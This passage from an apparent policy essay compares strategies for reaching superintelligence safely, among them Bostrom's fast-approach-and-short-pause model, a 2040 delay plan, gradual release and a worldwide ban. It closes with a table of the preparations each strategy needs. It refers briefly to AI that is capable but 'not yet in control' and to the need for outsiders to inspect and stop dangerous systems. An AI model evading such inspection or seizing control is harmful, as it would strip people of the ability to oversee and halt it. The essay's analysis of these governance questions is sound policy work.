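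For Hammond's question, the model's main problem is that it has no term for the quality of institutions. A faster approach to AGI helps in the model because it leaves more time to study the real system. But it would also give governments less time to learn how to inspect AI companies, which they would need to do to enforce the pause. If a rushed society were less able to pause, the faster approach could end in disaster.

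Bostrom thinks a poorly implemented pause could do more harm than good. He also expects that AI just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons, and this danger would shorten the best pause. Better defences against those weapons would make a long pause less dangerous. Adapting to weaker AI could therefore be valuable even to somebody who wants superintelligence soon.

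Although they reach different conclusions, Plan A and Bostrom's model both include a pause when AI is very capable but not yet in control, and both use that AI to help make its successors safe. They differ mainly on whether to slow down before that point. Whether slowing down earlier is better depends on how much society would do to prepare in the extra years, which can't be determined from Bostrom's equations or a fictional scenario.

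### What each position needs from society

Much of the adaptation people discuss, such as protecting schools from AI-written homework, isn't necessary for safe superintelligence on any of these views. On nearly all of them, though, someone outside the AI companies must be able to find out what the most advanced systems can do and have the power to stop a dangerous one. Inspecting or stopping a company's AI is a restriction rather than adaptation in the strict sense, but a government that can't adapt will probably struggle to inspect or stop these systems.

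The table follows each position's reasoning to what it implies about particular preparations:

| Position | Necessary | Helpful | Irrelevant or able to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay until 2040 (Plan A) | Skilled regulators, inspections that rival countries trust, and income for people who lose their jobs | AI forecasting tools and defences against biological attacks | Retraining for jobs that AI will soon do |
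| Gradual release | Institutions that can adjust to each model before the next arrives | Public experience with AI and reports of incidents | Detailed plans for systems far beyond today's |
| Leaving some problems to superintelligence | Solutions to problems that come early, and laws that will soon be impossible to pass | AI advisers that leaders trust and use | Details that an aligned superintelligence could work out later |
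| A worldwide ban (MIRI) | Governments able to detect and stop forbidden projects | Public understanding of the danger | Better courts, cybersecurity or unemployment pay, except where they make a ban easier to enforce |
| A fast approach and a short pause (Bostrom) | The ability to pause and to act on safety tests | Defences and medicines that keep death rates low during the pause | Reforms that would take decades and do nothing for the pause |
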